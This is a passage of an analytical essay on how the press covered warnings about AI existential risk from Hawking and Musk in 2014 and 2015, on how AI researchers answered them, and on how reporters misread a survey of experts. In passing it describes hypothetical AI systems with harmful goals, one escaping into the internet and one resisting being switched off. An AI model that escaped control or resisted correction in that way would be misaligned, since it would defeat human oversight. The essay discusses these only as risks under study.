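RNZ combined the BBC's paraphrase and Hawking's quotation into a claim stronger than either. Hawking had warned about full AI, but RNZ's opening attributed the danger to the efforts to create thinking machines, which were already under way. The Associated Press didn't mention the speech system, so its readers could not tell that Hawking had been answering a question and might well have thought he was making an announcement, but it kept his remark that primitive AI was useful. Of these four reports, only The Independent's mentioned anything people might do about the danger, because it quoted the article it had published in May.

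Some writers added things Hawking had not said. City AM's *Stephen Hawking: Artificial intelligence could end the human race* called the threat a "robot revolution". Silicon UK reported that he had suggested mankind faced "judgement day", also the subtitle of the second Terminator film. Zipkin (2014), in *Stephen Hawking: Artificial Intelligence Could 'End the Human Race'*, asked readers of Entrepreneur magazine whether they remembered Skynet.

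A radio item that evening, *Could Artificial Intelligence signal the end of the human race?* (2014), opened with robots wiping out humanity in films like *The Terminator* and reported Hawking's warning that fiction "could become fact". Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, was then asked how seriously to take this. Ingram, also at Imperial, republished much of the BBC's text and described Shanahan as one of many academics with a less pessimistic outlook. The BBC's video page was headlined *Stephen Hawking: 'AI could spell end of the human race'*, while in the summary below it Hawking said that new technology had many benefits "but also some risks".

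Two months later, the media were repeating the sentence without a news event to prompt it. According to Robohub's *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* (2015), the BBC radio programme *The Inquiry* introduced an episode by noting that "serious scientists like Stephen Hawking" had given this warning. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, paired it with Hawking's 2010 warning that aliens might destroy humanity, and observed that together they could imply that people should neither look for aliens nor try to build superior machines. The 2014 article had recommended studying the risks so that people could enjoy the benefits.

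Tegmark disliked how the press had covered the subject. He wrote that he had rolled his eyes at a Daily Mail headline in which Hawking warned about the "Rise of Robots", and that he had lost count of similar articles, typically illustrated with an evil-looking robot carrying a weapon. He made the usual objections to treating consciousness, malice or metal bodies as the danger, and blamed the media's preference for frightening stories. His criticism was partly fair, but neither his own article, which had opened with a Hollywood film, nor Hawking's answer to the BBC had explained the problem of goals. Journalists who wanted to tell readers why the machines would be dangerous had to find an explanation elsewhere, and films were the easiest source.

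### The man and the voice

Hawking's fame had nothing to do with AI, and people soon disputed whether a physicist's opinion on it deserved this much attention. He was one of the few living scientists whom most newspaper readers could recognise from a photograph, and he had appeared as himself on *The Simpsons*. A later biography by Charles Seife was subtitled *The Selling of a Scientific Celebrity*. An editor could put Hawking's name in a headline without explaining who he was, but would have had to explain who Russell was, even though Russell's agreement was better evidence of what AI researchers thought.

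Hawking's illness made typing slow and difficult, as he reminded Oliver, so he answered most questions in a few short sentences. His sentence about the end of the human race has 14 words and makes sense on its own. This makes it easy to quote accurately, but people can just as easily leave out the question he was answering, his remark that primitive forms of AI had proved useful, or the word "full" before "artificial intelligence".

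Hawking warned people about clever software while depending on it himself, and he did so in a synthetic voice that sounded like a machine's. Reporters enjoyed the contrast. Oliver joked about it, asking whether he was talking to Hawking or to a sentient computer that had taken over his voice. ("Both of us," Hawking said.) The BBC reported, under the subheading "Robotic voice", that Hawking had kept the old sound because it had become his "trademark". RNZ devoted the last four of its twelve paragraphs to the speech system and the voice, and did not mention jobs or Carpenter's doubts. The contrast is a little misleading, because software that guesses the next word was no threat to anyone, and Hawking himself had distinguished it from the AI he feared.

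There was also a new film about Hawking, *The Theory of Everything*, which opened in American cinemas in November 2014 and in British ones on New Year's Day 2015. It stars Eddie Redmayne as Hawking and is mainly about his first marriage and his illness. The film probably made editors keener to run stories about him that winter, but the BBC's report on the interview doesn't mention it, and his new speech system would have been reason enough to talk to him.

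## What did Elon Musk's statements add in 2014?

Two days after Hawking told John Oliver that he would lose a fight with a robot, Elon Musk brought up the same danger on an American business channel. Musk ran the electric-car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and had invested in two AI companies. Like Hawking, he was famous for other things, but reporters could present him as someone who had seen the AI industry from the inside. Between June and November 2014, he made five widely reported statements about AI.

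### An investor on CNBC

CNBC interviewed Musk on 17 June because it had put SpaceX first in its annual list of "disruptor" companies. Julia Boorstin asked about his recent investment in Vicarious, a San Francisco company that hoped to give software human-level vision and language. Musk said he had also invested in DeepMind, a London AI company, before Google bought it, and that he wasn't investing to make a return. "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence," he said, because he thought the outcome could be dangerous.

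Kelly Evans, the other interviewer, asked how AI was dangerous. Musk said there had been movies about this, such as *The Terminator*. She then asked which dangers anyone could do something about, and he said he didn't know. TheBlaze's *Why Billionaire Elon Musk Is Worried About Artificial Intelligence* (2014) presented that answer as a reply to a different question, about what AI could be used for.

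In 2012 reporters had added the Terminator to Huw Price's argument, but Musk brought it up himself. He said the people who built the AI in the film had not expected that outcome, and he quoted Monty Python's line that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. But he didn't explain how a machine might surprise its makers, so viewers had only the film to go on.

The headlines focused on the film and the robots. The headline of BGR's *Elon Musk* went on to say "Yes, We Should Fear Terminator-Style Artificial Intelligence". Weiss (2014), *Elon Musk*, was headlined "I'm Afraid of a 'Terminator'-Like Catastrophe", a sentence Musk had not said. On talk radio, Glenn Beck (2014) told listeners that Musk was keeping an eye on developments "like killer robots". Perhaps few of these people had seen the exchange. Consumerist's *Elon Musk Cites ‘Terminator’ As A Reason To “Keep An Eye On”* (2014) took the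 words from a transcript on Business Insider and guessed that CNBC had cut "the fun parts" from its online video.

Evans also suggested escaping to Mars, and Musk replied that the AI would chase people there pretty quickly. Newman's *Elon Musk* (2014), in Time, used this reply as its headline. Musk had probably been thinking about the idea for two years, though the reply sounds like a joke. Gizmodo, retelling a later New York Times history, traced the idea to DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. In 2012, Musk told Hassabis that a Mars colony would be a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis answered that this would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow.

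### More dangerous than nukes

Musk posted his best-known tweet unprompted on the night of 2 August. Entrepreneur's *Artificial Intelligence Has Elon Musk Deeply Concerned* reports that he had just been praising a joke in the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*. He recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, wrote that people needed to be "super careful with AI", and called it "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet, he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but called this "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.

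The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* reported that thousands of people shared or liked the first tweet. The newspaper wrote that such remarks were easy to dismiss as overdramatic, but harder to dismiss when they came from an inventor and entrepreneur as prominent as Musk.

Even a tweet short enough to reprint whole did not always survive the headline:

- Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reprinted both tweets, neither of which mentions robots.
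- Raw Story (2014) joined the two in its headline, so that it was now "increasingly probable" that AI would be more dangerous than nukes. Musk had used those words about the boot loader.
- Newcomb (2014), in *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*, told readers of ABC News that AI, and not nuclear war, was what Musk feared most. He had not ranked his fears.

The word "potentially" in Musk's tweet limits the comparison to how much harm AI and nuclear weapons could do. Thousands of nuclear weapons existed in 2014 and superintelligence did not, so a reader could accept the tweet and still worry more about the weapons that year. The comparison also fits Bostrom's argument poorly in one respect, because a bomb does harm when somebody decides to use it, whereas Bostrom was worried about a machine that its owners could not control. Bill Joy had compared intelligent machines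 with nuclear weapons in a long essay in 2000, but Musk made the comparison in five words, which was short enough for any editor to print.

The tweet led some reporters to the people who studied the subject. Three days later, CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014) noted that press reports had named the Cambridge centre and Bostrom's institute among the few places working on it. Other reporters seem to have known *Superintelligence* only slightly. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* said the book "involves a robot uprising".

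### The spam filter and the demon

In early October, at a Vanity Fair conference, Musk came closest to explaining the danger. He described a machine that repeatedly improves itself and whose "utility function", the measure it uses to score outcomes, is harmful to humanity. His example was a program designed to get rid of spam that concludes the best way is to get rid of humans. This illustrates the wrong-goal argument, because the program would achieve its goal by eliminating the people who send spam.

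*Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014) reported Musk's explanation of how this could happen, but began with HAL, Skynet and *The Matrix* as stories of machines that "become sentient" and decide to wipe people out. A spam filter would not need to be sentient to kill people in the way Musk described. According to IBTimes UK, when the interviewer, Walter Isaacson, asked Musk whether he read too much science fiction, Musk said, "Yes, that's possible. Probably."

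Musk used a much more famous image two weeks later, on 24 October, when he spoke at MIT for the centenary of its aeronautics department. Jaime Peraire, the head of the department, interviewed him, and then the audience asked questions, mostly about space. One person asked whether Musk planned to enter the field of AI, and whether the technology was anywhere near ready.

The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* transcribed the answer. Musk said that people should be very careful about AI and that, if he had to guess, it was probably "our biggest existential threat". He was "increasingly inclined to think that there should be some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international, to keep anyone from doing something very foolish. He continued, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon." He reminded the audience of stories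 in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, which "doesn't work out". Asked whether no HAL 9000 would be going to Mars, he said that HAL was a puppy dog by comparison.

Musk's answer covers all four of Entman's framing functions. He gives a problem (a threat to human existence), a cause (builders who overrate their control), a judgement (they are being foolish) and a remedy (oversight). Most reports included the remedy, usually close to the demon remark. Ten outlets, among them Salon, Live Science and CNN Money, included it in the text, but none of them put it in the headline.

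Reports differed in how they treated Musk's remark about oversight. *Elon Musk Compares Building Artificial Intelligence To "Summoning The Demon"* (2014), a blogger's copy of TechCrunch's story, mentioned regulation and then continued, "But wait, there's more! And by more, I mean demons and holy water." *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, which the Oxford Martin School reposted from The Independent, quoted Musk on the existential threat and the demon but left out the sentence about oversight between them.

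Other reporters included Musk's call for oversight but made it sound firmer. He had hedged it with "increasingly inclined", "some" and "maybe". Salon's *We’re summoning the demon* (2014) reported that he strongly suggested there must be strict regulations, and Digital Trends' *Elon Musk warns MIT students against ‘summoning the demon’ of AI* said oversight would stop machines "from enslaving humanity". Electrek's *Elon Musk* (2014) misquoted him as saying "Increasingly scientists think there should be some regulatory oversight", which attributed his own tentative opinion to a growing number of scientists.

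Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon illustrated overconfidence well and put the responsibility on the people doing the summoning. But a demon is malicious and exists before anyone summons it, whereas an engineer who writes a bad goal for a spam filter creates the danger himself. HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* shows how easily the image displaced the argument. It reported Musk's call for oversight, but explained the danger as "Skynet-level AI" that could wreak havoc "in the wrong hands", which is a problem of bad owners rather than lost control.

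Coverage of Musk's MIT appearance that focused on space emphasized other topics. SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk* based the rest of its headline, "Lipstick or a Colony on Mars?", on a remark about how people spend their money. MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* reported his plans for landing rockets and did not mention AI. TechNewsWorld observed that Musk had answered questions for more than an hour, but that "the seconds he devoted to artificial intelligence" caught the audience's attention.

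### Five years, ten at most

Musk made the fifth statement in November, in a comment on Edge beneath Jaron Lanier's essay "The Myth of AI". The comment soon disappeared, but *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves it. Musk began by claiming that progress in AI, "not referring to narrow AI" (programs that do one kind of task), was incredibly fast. He wrote that nobody without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could know how fast. He then predicted that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay within five years, or ten at the most.

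Musk added that the leading companies recognised the danger but believed they could control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping into the internet.

Someone had saved a picture of the comment, and one reader in the LessWrong discussion *Musk on AGI Timeframes* pointed out that such a picture was easy to fake. The comment seems to have been genuine. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that Musk's spokespeople had confirmed it, and SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* reported that he had meant it to stay private. Copies of the comment differ slightly. SlashGear's has "artificial general intelligence" in the first sentence and includes a remark that he was normally "super pro technology".

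The headlines left out the longer limit of ten years and mentioned robots again. Business Insider published *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years*, and the Daily Mail's headline was about robots that could kill everyone in "FIVE YEARS". TechRadar's *Elon Musk warns technology could kill us in five years* did give the ten-year limit in its text.

Musk's statement is hard to test because he predicted a risk and did not define "something seriously dangerous". On the most natural reading, he expected general AI to be capable of great harm by November 2019, or November 2024 at the latest.

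The first date in Musk's warning, 2019, passed without the danger he had described. In 2017 Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* reported that computers were mastering poker and video games but could not approximate general intelligence, and mentioned a security robot that had just ended up in a fountain. Computers still lacked general intelligence two years later. Self-driving cars had killed people by 2019, but they were narrow systems, which Musk had excluded from his warning.

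By November 2024, ChatGPT and its rivals could write, program and answer questions across many fields. Musk had therefore been closer on the speed of progress than Reese, who thought, in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, that the technology in films was a century or more away. But no AI had escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so Musk was wrong if he meant that such an event would happen within ten years. He may have meant only that the chance of one would become worth worrying about. The lack of a catastrophe doesn't refute that claim, but it was too vague to deserve much credit. Business Insider's headline was a plain prediction that machines would turn on people, and it was wrong.

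### An inventor with an outsider's warning

In 2011, reporters presented the hopeful inventor and the gloomy outsider as separate characters. Musk was an inventor who gave the outsider's warning, and several reporters introduced him as a real-life Tony Stark, the engineer who becomes Iron Man in the comics. Hawking's authority came from physics, whereas Musk claimed to have seen AI research firsthand. That sounds like better evidence, but nobody outside DeepMind could check it because he never said what he had seen there.

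Musk also differed from Hawking in wanting governments involved. Hawking and his co-authors had called for research, and the BBC reported no remedy from Hawking in December. Musk's request was unusual for a technology entrepreneur. Electrek called it "strangely uncharacteristic", and a later Vanity Fair article, excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat*, described oversight as "anathema to Silicon Valley".

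Sceptics suspected that Musk was putting on a performance. HotHardware wondered whether he was "just trying to rile people up", and the Daily Dot suggested that he was getting into the Halloween spirit. He may also have had a commercial motive, since he owned part of Vicarious, and talk of nearly exponential progress could make an AI company look more valuable. Fear of extinction was also useful to SpaceX, because he told the MIT audience that a colony on Mars would be "insurance" against it.

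The Mars explanation fits his statements poorly, because he had told CNBC that the AI would follow people there. He had also said in June that he invested to watch the field and wasn't seeking a return. He gave the same reason three years later, according to AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017). His account is consistent, but we have only his word for his motive, and an investor can both watch a company and profit from it. His $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015 is better evidence that he was worried, because it cost him money. The New York Times (2018) mentioned the gift in its account of his quarrel with Mark Zuckerberg over AI.

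## How did AI researchers answer, and who counted as an expert?

Hawking was a physicist and Musk an investor, so journalists and readers wanted to know whether people who worked on AI agreed with them. Several AI researchers replied in public between November 2014 and autumn 2015. Most thought people should worry less, but one who replied to Hawking shared his concern.

### Replies from people in the field

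Rodney Brooks told everyone to relax about AI. He had run MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab for a decade and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum, according to MIT CSAIL's *Former CSAIL director's fear* (2014). His article first appeared on the website of his newer company, Rethink Robotics, and Robohub then republished it as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014). Motherboard said he had made an excellent case, but it introduced Musk and Hawking as "luminaries" and Brooks as the founder of a company whose robot put people out of work.

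Brooks thought people had mistaken progress in one part of intelligence for progress in all of it. Deep learning, which trains large networks on many examples, could tell whether a picture showed a cat. It did little to help a machine understand what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it gave the machine no wants of its own. He didn't expect faster computers to fill the gap. People had flown winged aircraft for more than a century before engineers could land one on a branch, as birds do, and they managed it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. A malevolent AI would need to understand the world and the people in it, which Brooks thought would most likely take centuries. He thought that with spectacular luck, machines might have "the intentionality of a lizard" in thirty years.

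Brooks's best example was the Roomba, which can find its way around rearranged furniture and circle over a dirty patch until it is clean. It has no concept of houses or humans, and it treats a person like any other obstacle. Brooks meant this to be reassuring. He was answering the fear of an AI that is "intentionally evil to us", which was the version many newspapers had printed. But Huw Price had warned in 2012 about machines whose interests don't include us. The Roomba already fits that description, and it is harmless because it is weak.

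Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied in an essay in December 2014. A reader who shared it on LessWrong, in *Etzioni*, took it to mean that general AI wouldn't happen, "at least not any time soon". Etzioni repeated his case in 2016, after Google's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go, telling the technology site GeekWire that AlphaGo was "nothing more than a fancy calculator" that couldn't explain its moves and didn't know it had won. His employer had an interest in the argument, since Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen had formed the institute in 2014 to focus on AI's benefits and to counter alarming messages about it, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*.

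Andrew Ng, the chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-remembered comparison. In February 2015 he told Splinter, in *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might live on Mars in a few hundred years and die of pollution there, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now". A year later, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quoted a shorter version: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars."

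The short version is a stronger claim. In 2015 Ng was explaining what he chose to work on, and he conceded that some AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but by 2016 he was telling other people what not to worry about. The 2015 interviewer also asked him whether sentient AI might exist in forty years, and noticed that he didn't answer.

The computer scientist David Dowe answered Hawking in The Conversation two days after the BBC interview and largely agreed. He quoted Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, who had written in 1967 that very intelligent machines were not a near prospect but that people should think hard about the dangers before they arose. Solomonoff expected the change to be sudden, so that researchers with no experience of seriously intelligent machines might have a very intelligent one "a month or so later". Dowe added that computers could go out of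 control without consciously taking over. For instance, a bad automatic translation might turn a speech recognition error into a faulty instruction to another machine. He wanted scriptwriters and AI researchers to work out such scenarios together, to get more people talking about them.

*Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, another reply from an AI expert, called Hawking "simultaneously wrong and right" and said that computers would never enslave people.

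Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz had the best claim to speak for the profession. Dietterich was president of AAAI, and Horvitz had chaired the society's Asilomar panel in 2009. They posted the opening of their reply, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), on 26 January. The final version, *Rise of Concerns About AI*, came out that October in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists. They thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what researchers knew about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem takes. For some problems, the work grows so quickly with size that even a far faster machine can solve only slightly larger ones. But they accepted that a system that redesigned itself might make significant jumps in ability, and they wanted computer scientists to keep studying loss of control even if the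 risks were "very small and far in the future".

They were as unlucky with pictures as Price had been. Communications of the ACM illustrated their article with HAL's camera eye, and The Irish Times' *Web Log* began its report on the article with humanity's long fear of robots and with *2001*.

### Is the danger too far off to matter?

Brooks, Etzioni and Ng all relied on the claim that the danger was far off. To support it, Brooks cited a study in which Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts had done no better than anyone else, and forecasters had tended to put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess", which is an equally good reason to distrust Musk's forecast of five to ten years and Brooks's own forecast of centuries.

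Max Tegmark, who had organised Hawking's article, replied to the sceptics on Edge with a list of eight misconceptions. He wrote that nobody knew the probability of human-level AI within our lifetimes, but that most of the AI researchers at a conference he had attended put it above 50 per cent. His own institute had held the conference, and researchers who accept such an invitation probably take the idea more seriously than their colleagues do. He also wrote that it would be foolish to dismiss the possibility as mere science fiction, a weaker claim that doesn't depend on the figure.

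In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of AAAI when superintelligence would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 7.5 per cent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent never. Etzioni published the results under the headline that experts didn't think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. But he had asked only about dates, and someone can believe that a danger is decades away and also that preparing for it will take decades. Stuart Russell, Hawking's co-author, was among those who chose "more than 25 years". He and Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that Etzioni had not addressed the explanation of the danger that had made Bostrom's *Superintelligence* influential.

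Ng's comparison also depends on the problem building up slowly. Settlers on Mars would see their towns filling up and have generations to act. If Solomonoff was right about a sudden arrival, people would get no such warning about AI. Nobody knew in 2015 which of them was right, but Etzioni's argument from AlphaGo became much weaker once chatbots such as ChatGPT could handle many kinds of task.

### Would a machine want power?

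Ng told his interviewer that he saw no path for the software his colleagues wrote to "turn evil", and that most people he talked to didn't think their work was leading to sentience. Brooks wrote that deep learning did not give a machine intent. Both were arguing that intelligence does not come with a will to dominate.

Tegmark agreed that AI isn't malevolent by nature, but thought its goals might still clash with people's. Like Daniel Dewey, he compared people to ants in the way of a building project. He answered the objection that machines have no goals by saying that programmers give many of them goals and build them to achieve those goals as effectively as possible. He also rejected the objection that machines couldn't control people, saying that people control tigers by being smarter, not stronger.

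The answer about goals is incomplete, since chess programs have goals too and are harmless. To be dangerous, a machine would also have to act in the world and find ways to reach its goal that its makers hadn't thought of. Brooks and Ng were right that no machine they worked with in 2014 could do much of this. But if a machine could, Tegmark was right that it would not need to hate anyone to be dangerous.

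Dietterich and Horvitz came closest to the wrong-goal argument that most reporters had missed. They named it after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. A self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might take this literally, drive at 125 miles an hour and put pedestrians at risk. They wrote that many stories about out-of-control superintelligence were variations on this theme, and that the problem wasn't new. Their solution was to build systems that work out what people intend, ask when they are unsure, and always remain open to correction. Bostrom would presumably have agreed that a safe machine should do this, but he doubted that engineers could be sure of getting it right in a machine much cleverer than they were.

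### Does the alarm do harm?

Brooks called worry about evil AI "pure fear mongering" and an immense waste of time. AI researchers disliked any kind of excitement about AI because they had lived through "AI winters", periods when funders lost patience with the field and withdrew their money. According to Galanos's talk *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, researchers in symbolic AI, who represent knowledge as explicit symbols and rules, were wary of another winter and often criticised talk of existential risk.

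Tegmark partly agreed with the researchers. He repeated his complaint about pictures of armed robots, and wrote that within a day the media had described an open letter from his institute as "apocalyptic". But he thought safety research was a normal part of developing any technology, just as people who learned to make fire later developed fire extinguishers. That answers the charge that such research wastes time, but not the worry that frightening headlines might put off funders or students. Brooks, however, gave no example of a project that had suffered.

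Some researchers also complained that talk of extinction drew attention away from harm that was already happening or close. Ng worried more about jobs, and InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) reported his view that the worst case was widespread unemployment. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted their colleagues to concentrate on near-term risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, instructions that machines take too literally, sudden handovers between machines and people, and the effect of automation on wages and wealth. Airline accidents had already shown the danger of handovers. A pilot who has not been paying close attention may not understand what the aircraft is doing when he or she takes over from the autopilot.

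The coverage gives this complaint some support. Reporters had mostly dropped the parts of Hawking's article about weapons and jobs, and in 2014 editors with room for only one headline usually chose extinction. Price thinks people don't have to choose between the two kinds of risk. In his 2023 paper, he asked why they shouldn't care about both, since anyone who regulates AI will have to deal with both. He also quoted Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh's point that decisions people make about a technology now may constrain what they can do about it later. Price admitted that time and money are limited, but he thought this was a reason for the two groups to work together.

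### The famous and the qualified

The last misconception on Tegmark's list was that people who worry about AI don't understand how computers work. He reported that the AI researchers at the conference laughed hard when someone mentioned this claim. Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, took a similar suspicion seriously and followed the public warnings from 2014 to 2018 to find out who had made AI look like an existential threat.

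Galanos started from expert studies, a field concerned with what makes someone an expert and why other people accept them as one. An "expanding expert" is someone eminent in one field whom the press presents as an authority on another. Nobody doubted that the scientists and entrepreneurs who gave the warnings knew their own fields, but Galanos considered their knowledge of AI questionable. In the later talk, Galanos said more bluntly that Hawking and Musk had "little to no AI programming knowledge". The study's chronology shows statements in the press building on one another and then reaching government documents, with an "overall absence of experts in these debates". Galanos recommended bringing AI experts into policymaking and investigating both the origins of the institutes that study the future and the networks that connect the famous commentators.

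Stuart Russell doesn't fit easily into this account, because he was a leading AI researcher and had signed the article that The Independent headlined with Hawking's name. Anyone who judged by the headline would have taken the article as a physicist's opinion. Even Müller and Bostrom, who knew the field well, cited it as "Hawking et al.", though only because academic custom names the first author and the four who signed it had listed themselves alphabetically.

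Brooks, Etzioni, Ng, Dietterich and Horvitz had also spoken up. Much of what they wrote appeared on company websites, on specialist sites and in a professional magazine, which have far fewer readers than the BBC. Galanos's finding therefore describes who was prominent in the debate more convincingly than it describes who took part.

More AI experts would have improved the coverage but not settled the question, because the experts disagreed. Galanos's talk also covers Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, who later became one of the best-known people to warn of existential risk. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?*, Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues (2025) gave their answers as five experts. The article introduced the danger with a warning from the "godfather of AI", whereas an article in 2015 would probably have used one from Hawking.

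Doubts about a speaker's expertise also don't refute an argument that readers can check for themselves. Hawking's lack of programming experience doesn't affect whether a machine with a badly chosen goal would resist being switched off. Expertise matters much more when the speaker offers a judgement without reasons. Musk's readers had only his word about progress at DeepMind, and Hawking gave the BBC very little reasoning, so it was fair to ask how much either of them knew about AI. It was fair to ask the same of Brooks, who knew better than almost anyone what robots could do in 2014 but had himself cited evidence that experts can't predict what robots will do later.

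### How sure does a sceptic have to be?

In a 2023 paper, Price proposes rules for deciding whom to listen to about an unfamiliar risk. Price advises people to listen to experts as far as they can identify them, to be suspicious of themselves if they start to dislike a messenger because of the message, and to remember that others may attack the messenger because their own interests are at stake.

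Price's example was the space shuttle Challenger. On the day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that the cold could make the seals in the booster rockets fail. NASA officials were scornful, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management said it had aimed for a risk of disaster of 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price conceded that the experts were much easier to identify in that case, because they had designed the part. In AI, he said, there are major figures on both sides.

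But Price argued that the two sides don't need equally strong evidence. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the heavier burden of proof falls on the side whose mistake would do more harm. Price thought that in the case of AI, this was the side that wanted to dismiss the risk.

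Some invented numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose a sceptic is 99 per cent sure that nobody will build a superintelligence this century, and thinks that if somebody did, the chance of it destroying humanity would be only 1 in 100. The overall chance is then

1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Price took his rough ceiling for an acceptable risk to the whole species, 1 in 10 million, from aviation. The risk is a thousand times higher on the sceptic's own figures. The comparison is crude, because the sceptic's figure covers a century and Price's covers a single flight, but a sceptic would need to be extraordinarily confident to put the risk below the ceiling.

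Price's principle is useful only when there is some reason to think the probability isn't negligible, because anyone can invent a catastrophe and give it a chance of 1 in 10,000. To decide whether there is such a reason, readers still have to weigh the argument and the experts' views. The principle also supports studying a risk rather than frightening people about it. Dietterich and Horvitz, who thought the risk was probably very small, had already agreed that it should be studied.

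### Eighteen per cent of what?

Reporters could look for a survey instead of relying on one famous person. Müller and Bostrom carried one out in 2012 and 2013 and published the full results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents then divided 100 per cent among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they gave existential catastrophe 18 per cent.

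| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| People at conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 18% |

In May 2015 The Epoch Times presented an average probability as a share of the experts, reporting that "a full 18 percent believe" that a superintelligence, if one emerged, would cause an existential catastrophe. DaveS7 (2015) quoted the passage on Slashdot in *What AI Experts Think About the Existential Risk of AI*.

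The average probability that experts give to a catastrophe can be very different from the share of experts who expect one. Among 100 experts, an average of 18 per cent could mean that each puts the chance at 18 per cent and none expects a catastrophe, or that 18 are certain of one and the other 82 rule it out. The Epoch Times described something like the second case, but the average can't show which is closer to the truth. A reporter could have found out, because Müller and Bostrom put the raw answers online. The mistake is easy to make because the table lists outcomes with percentages that add up to 100, like the results of a vote, and the note explaining that the figures are means is underneath it.

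Other sites then made it worse. Three days later came Naked Security's *1 in 5 experts believe artificial intelligence will pose an ‘existential threat’* (2015), whose headline dropped the condition that such machines would first have to exist. The article said 550 experts had been surveyed, but that was roughly how many Müller and Bostrom had invited. It also calculated that if everyone who hadn't replied was an optimist, one prominent researcher in twenty would still expect the end of the world. ThatsNonsense's *18% of experts claim AI will likely lead to end of humanity* appeared the same day and cited Naked Security, although its first sentence said only "possibly".

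Readers who disliked the alarm also mistook the figures for votes. One Slashdot commenter complained that The Epoch Times had emphasised the minority, and corrected it to "over half good, less than a third bad". Both versions imply that experts had split into a confident majority and a frightened minority, when many of them may have been unsure.

The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), published the previous December, had been more careful. It correctly referred to an "average probability" and gave it as 8 per cent, the figure for the most-cited authors. The overall figure is higher mainly because so many replies came from people at the conferences on general AI, who were committed to the idea that the field should pursue it. Müller and Bostrom drew their first two groups from conferences they had organised or hosted.

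They also knew that sceptics might not answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and a critic of AI for decades, told them that their questionnaire was biased and "a waste of time". They pressed 28 others who hadn't replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether the majority who didn't reply disagreed with those who did. Dietterich later refused to take part in a much larger survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of its questions were written from the "AI-doomer" point of view. If other sceptics also refuse, the averages will make the profession look more worried than it is.

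## How much coverage was there, and how alarming was it?

Max Tegmark wrote that he had lost count of the articles illustrated with an armed robot, and other researchers also relied on memory when they complained about frightening headlines. Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had chaired the Asilomar panel, tried to measure the coverage in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). They chose The New York Times because they knew of no other source that went back as far and was written for a general audience.

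### Thirty years of one newspaper

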